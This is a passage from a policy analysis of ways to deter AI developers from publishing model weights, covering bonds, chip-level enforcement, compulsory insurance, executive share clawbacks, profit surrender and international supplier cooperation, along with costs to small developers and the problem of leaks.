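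Courts might also block a large forfeit. American judges generally refuse to enforce a clause that makes one party pay far more than the other is likely to lose. A cloud company loses almost nothing when a customer publishes weights, so the customer could challenge the forfeit as a private penalty. Congress could write the forfeit into law, but the customer might then object on free-speech grounds. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) treats restricting open releases as a prior restraint, although it also says the First Amendment probably does not protect weights.

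Chips could enforce the terms. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which each chip carries a set of rules with an expiry date. When the rules expired, the chip would stop working or revert to a basic set. If renewal depended on complying with the terms, a regulator could punish a release by not renewing the rules. This threat is more credible than one that requires the regulator to act.

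The design has limits, because a developer willing to break the rules openly would also be willing to move to ordinary chips, according to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). The paper argues that it would be more useful for chips to stop weights from being copied to unapproved machines, which would prevent a release instead of punishing it. But many governments would refuse to rely on chips that a foreign power could switch off, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* acknowledges.

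### Compulsory insurance

If the law required insurance, a developer could not deploy a powerful model without a policy covering the harm it might cause. The insurer would pay after an accident, but before the release it could raise the premium, insist on safeguards or refuse coverage.

In 2001, Texas began requiring oil and gas drillers to carry insurance. Boomhower (2019) found in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* that the requirement substantially improved small companies' environmental records, and that these companies also produced less. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), small drillers broke water-protection rules less often and those with the worst records left the market, while large drillers hardly changed. This is what one would expect if small companies had been taking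 risks because they could not pay for the damage.

Published weights are harder to insure than oil wells. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) proposes that a few leading developers carry at least about $2 billion of catastrophe cover, not bought from a captive (a subsidiary that insures only its parent). Based on conversations with insurers, he expects a few hundred million dollars of cover to cost 6% to 10% of the policy limit each year, and thinks the market would probably fail much beyond $500 million. He suggests encouraging developers to form a mutual, an insurer they own together, and threatening to make insurance companies set up a joint pool if the developers don't. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the idea, though he says his employer did not fund the research.

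At those rates, a $500 million policy would cost $30 million to $50 million a year. But the developer would owe much of that for a closed model too, so only the extra premium for publishing would discourage a release. If the policy covered up to $2 billion, publishing would add $10 million to the insurer's expected damages, the same amount as for the developer with $2 billion in the earlier liability example. Even if the insurer charged three times that amount, a developer that stood to gain $300 million from publishing would pay the premium and publish.

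Insurance would therefore stop a determined developer only if the law required it for publishing and the insurer refused to cover the release. Insurers that expect few successful claims have little reason to refuse. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that insurance probably won't work without liability. A mutual insurer might be stricter, but its owners would include companies that lose customers to open models, and they might refuse coverage to limit competition.

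Many policies also cover only claims made while the policy is in force, but people can misuse published weights for years after the developer stops paying premiums. A proposal in Lawfare would make leading AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one of them could not pay, which would give each a reason to watch what the others release. Neither this proposal nor Trout's has become law.

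### Executives' own money

A smaller penalty may also be enough to deter an executive who gains far less from a release than the company does. A board could hold back $20 million of a chief executive's shares for five years and cancel them if the company published a model that had failed its safety test. Large British banks have similarly held back part of senior managers' bonuses for about a decade. The shares work like a small bond, since the executive does not have them yet and the board can cancel them without going to court.

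This would suit a company with a hired chief executive and an independent board. It would do little at DeepSeek, because Liang controls the company and would be deciding whether to cancel his own shares. Another company determined to publish could secretly promise to cover its executives' losses. The scheme could also make executives too cautious, because they would personally gain little from a harmless release but could lose a great deal if they misjudged one.

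A law could make executives pay damages as well. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill for American states from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. It would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes, and it would count as a developer anyone who controls a developer through day-to-day authority over releases. That could cover some executives, but not passive investors or board members without such authority.

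The bill would impose liability for a disaster, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, rather than for the release itself. For published weights, the harm would also have to be reasonably foreseeable and happen within five years. The company could still agree to pay damages an executive owes, because the bill bars only outsiders from covering a developer's liability. Read literally, that clause might even cancel a developer's liability insurance, though the drafters were evidently thinking of contracts with customers. The bill requires no bond or insurance, so there might not be enough money to pay the victims.

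### Surrender of profits

A court or regulator could make a developer give up whatever it earned from a prohibited release. Nobody would have to estimate the gain in advance, and a university group that had earned nothing would owe nothing. Judges often order this in fraud cases, and Chinese officials can confiscate the illegal gains of companies that break export rules. Nobody seems to have used this penalty against a developer for publishing weights.

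Making a developer surrender its profits does not deter by itself. A developer with a 90% chance of losing a $300 million gain still expects to keep $30 million, and a developer certain to lose the gain would only break even. To remove the expected profit when the chance is 90%, the court would have to take at least 1.11 times the gain, or $333 million, the same amount as the bond.

A court may also be unable to recover much of the gain. If $120 million of it came from fees and the rest from recognition and a higher valuation, a court that counted only fees would leave the developer with $180 million. In 2020 the US Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission can generally take no more than net profits when it recovers the proceeds of fraud. Z.ai is losing money, so under a similar rule it might owe nothing unless the court treated the release separately from the rest of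 the business.

Arranging payment before the release would make the penalty easier to collect. Cloud companies could keep a developer's share of hosting revenue in escrow until the model had passed its tests. A developer could also pledge shares to a trustee, so that the penalty recovered part of any rise in the developer's valuation. One per cent of Moonshot was worth about $500 million in October, more than the $333 million bond, and pledging it would not have tied up any cash. But the trustee might struggle to sell the shares if the release led to sanctions.

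### Why a determined developer would sign

A developer that already plans to publish has no reason to post a bond it expects to lose. It will post one only if that is a condition of getting something it needs, such as chips or permission to sell in a large market.

In the $300 million example, signing would cost the developer the whole gain from publishing, plus $27 million to keep the bond in place for a year. Signing would be worthwhile only if the chips or market were worth at least $327 million. A developer that never intended to publish would lose only the $27 million, so a bond would be much more attractive to the developers that least need deterring.

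A bond therefore cannot create new leverage. If access to chips is worth $100 million to a developer, a supplier cannot use a bond to make it give up $300 million. But a bond lets the supplier use its leverage before the release, when doing so is easier. A supplier that asks for a bond before delivering any chips only has to wait for the money, while one that threatens to cut off a customer after a release has to give up income to carry out the threat.

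A law could also make market access depend on a bond. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported that the testing requirement in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would cover open-source releases too, and Congress could require a bond as well. The June order against Anthropic and a request that OpenAI delay GPT-5.6 created a "de facto" licensing scheme, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. Officials who can delay a release could ask for a bond before allowing it. But both developers were planning closed releases, and in August the administration exempted open weights from its voluntary reviews.

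Even a developer that signed might not be risking its own money. A government that wanted its national champion to publish the weights could lend it the money for the bond and forgive the loan afterwards, much as it could reimburse the developer for a fine.

### The cost to small developers

Alibaba could afford $27 million a year, but a non-profit could not. Start-ups also tend to have a higher cost of capital. If a start-up's investors wanted a 20% return, the same bond would cost it $67 million a year.

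In principle, a small developer needs only a small bond. The university group with $1 million to gain would have to post about $1.1 million, which would cost it $89,000 a year. But a regulator cannot observe how much a developer stands to gain, and every developer would have a reason to understate it. Exempting models without dangerous abilities would help more, although somebody would still have to pay for the tests. Insurance in Texas moved production towards larger companies with better records. A similar shift in AI would be harder to defend, because being able to afford a bond does not make a developer careful.

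### Leaks and mistaken forfeiture

In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them as a torrent. If Meta had put up a bond that it would forfeit if anyone published the weights, it would have lost the money over a leak it did not intend. Such a bond would give developers a strong reason to protect their weights. A bond that covered only deliberate releases would be fairer, but it would tempt a developer to stage a theft.

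Mistakes also weaken deterrence. If a developer that keeps its weights private still has a 5% chance of losing the bond, publishing adds only 85 percentage points to the risk, and the bond has to rise from $333 million to about $353 million. An innocent developer would then lose nearly $18 million on average.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests responding to ambiguous evidence in stages, from questions and focused investigations to temporary pauses and partial penalties. A panel could freeze a bond while it investigated, and take only part of it for a careless leak. But the more discretion the panel had, the more a developer might hope to persuade it not to take the bond.

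### Suppliers outside the arrangement

Cloud companies could refuse to serve unlicensed developers, but that depends on their cooperating with the authorities, as *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) points out. A developer could avoid posting a bond by renting chips in a country that did not require one, or by using chips it already owned. Suppliers that took part would also risk losing customers to those that did not.

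The best remedy would be for every country with large AI data centres to join. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using export controls to keep chips concentrated in cooperative countries. The US has some power to do this with Nvidia's chips, but not with Huawei's chips in China. If a Chinese developer could train its next model on Huawei's chips, only the Chinese government could make it post a bond first.
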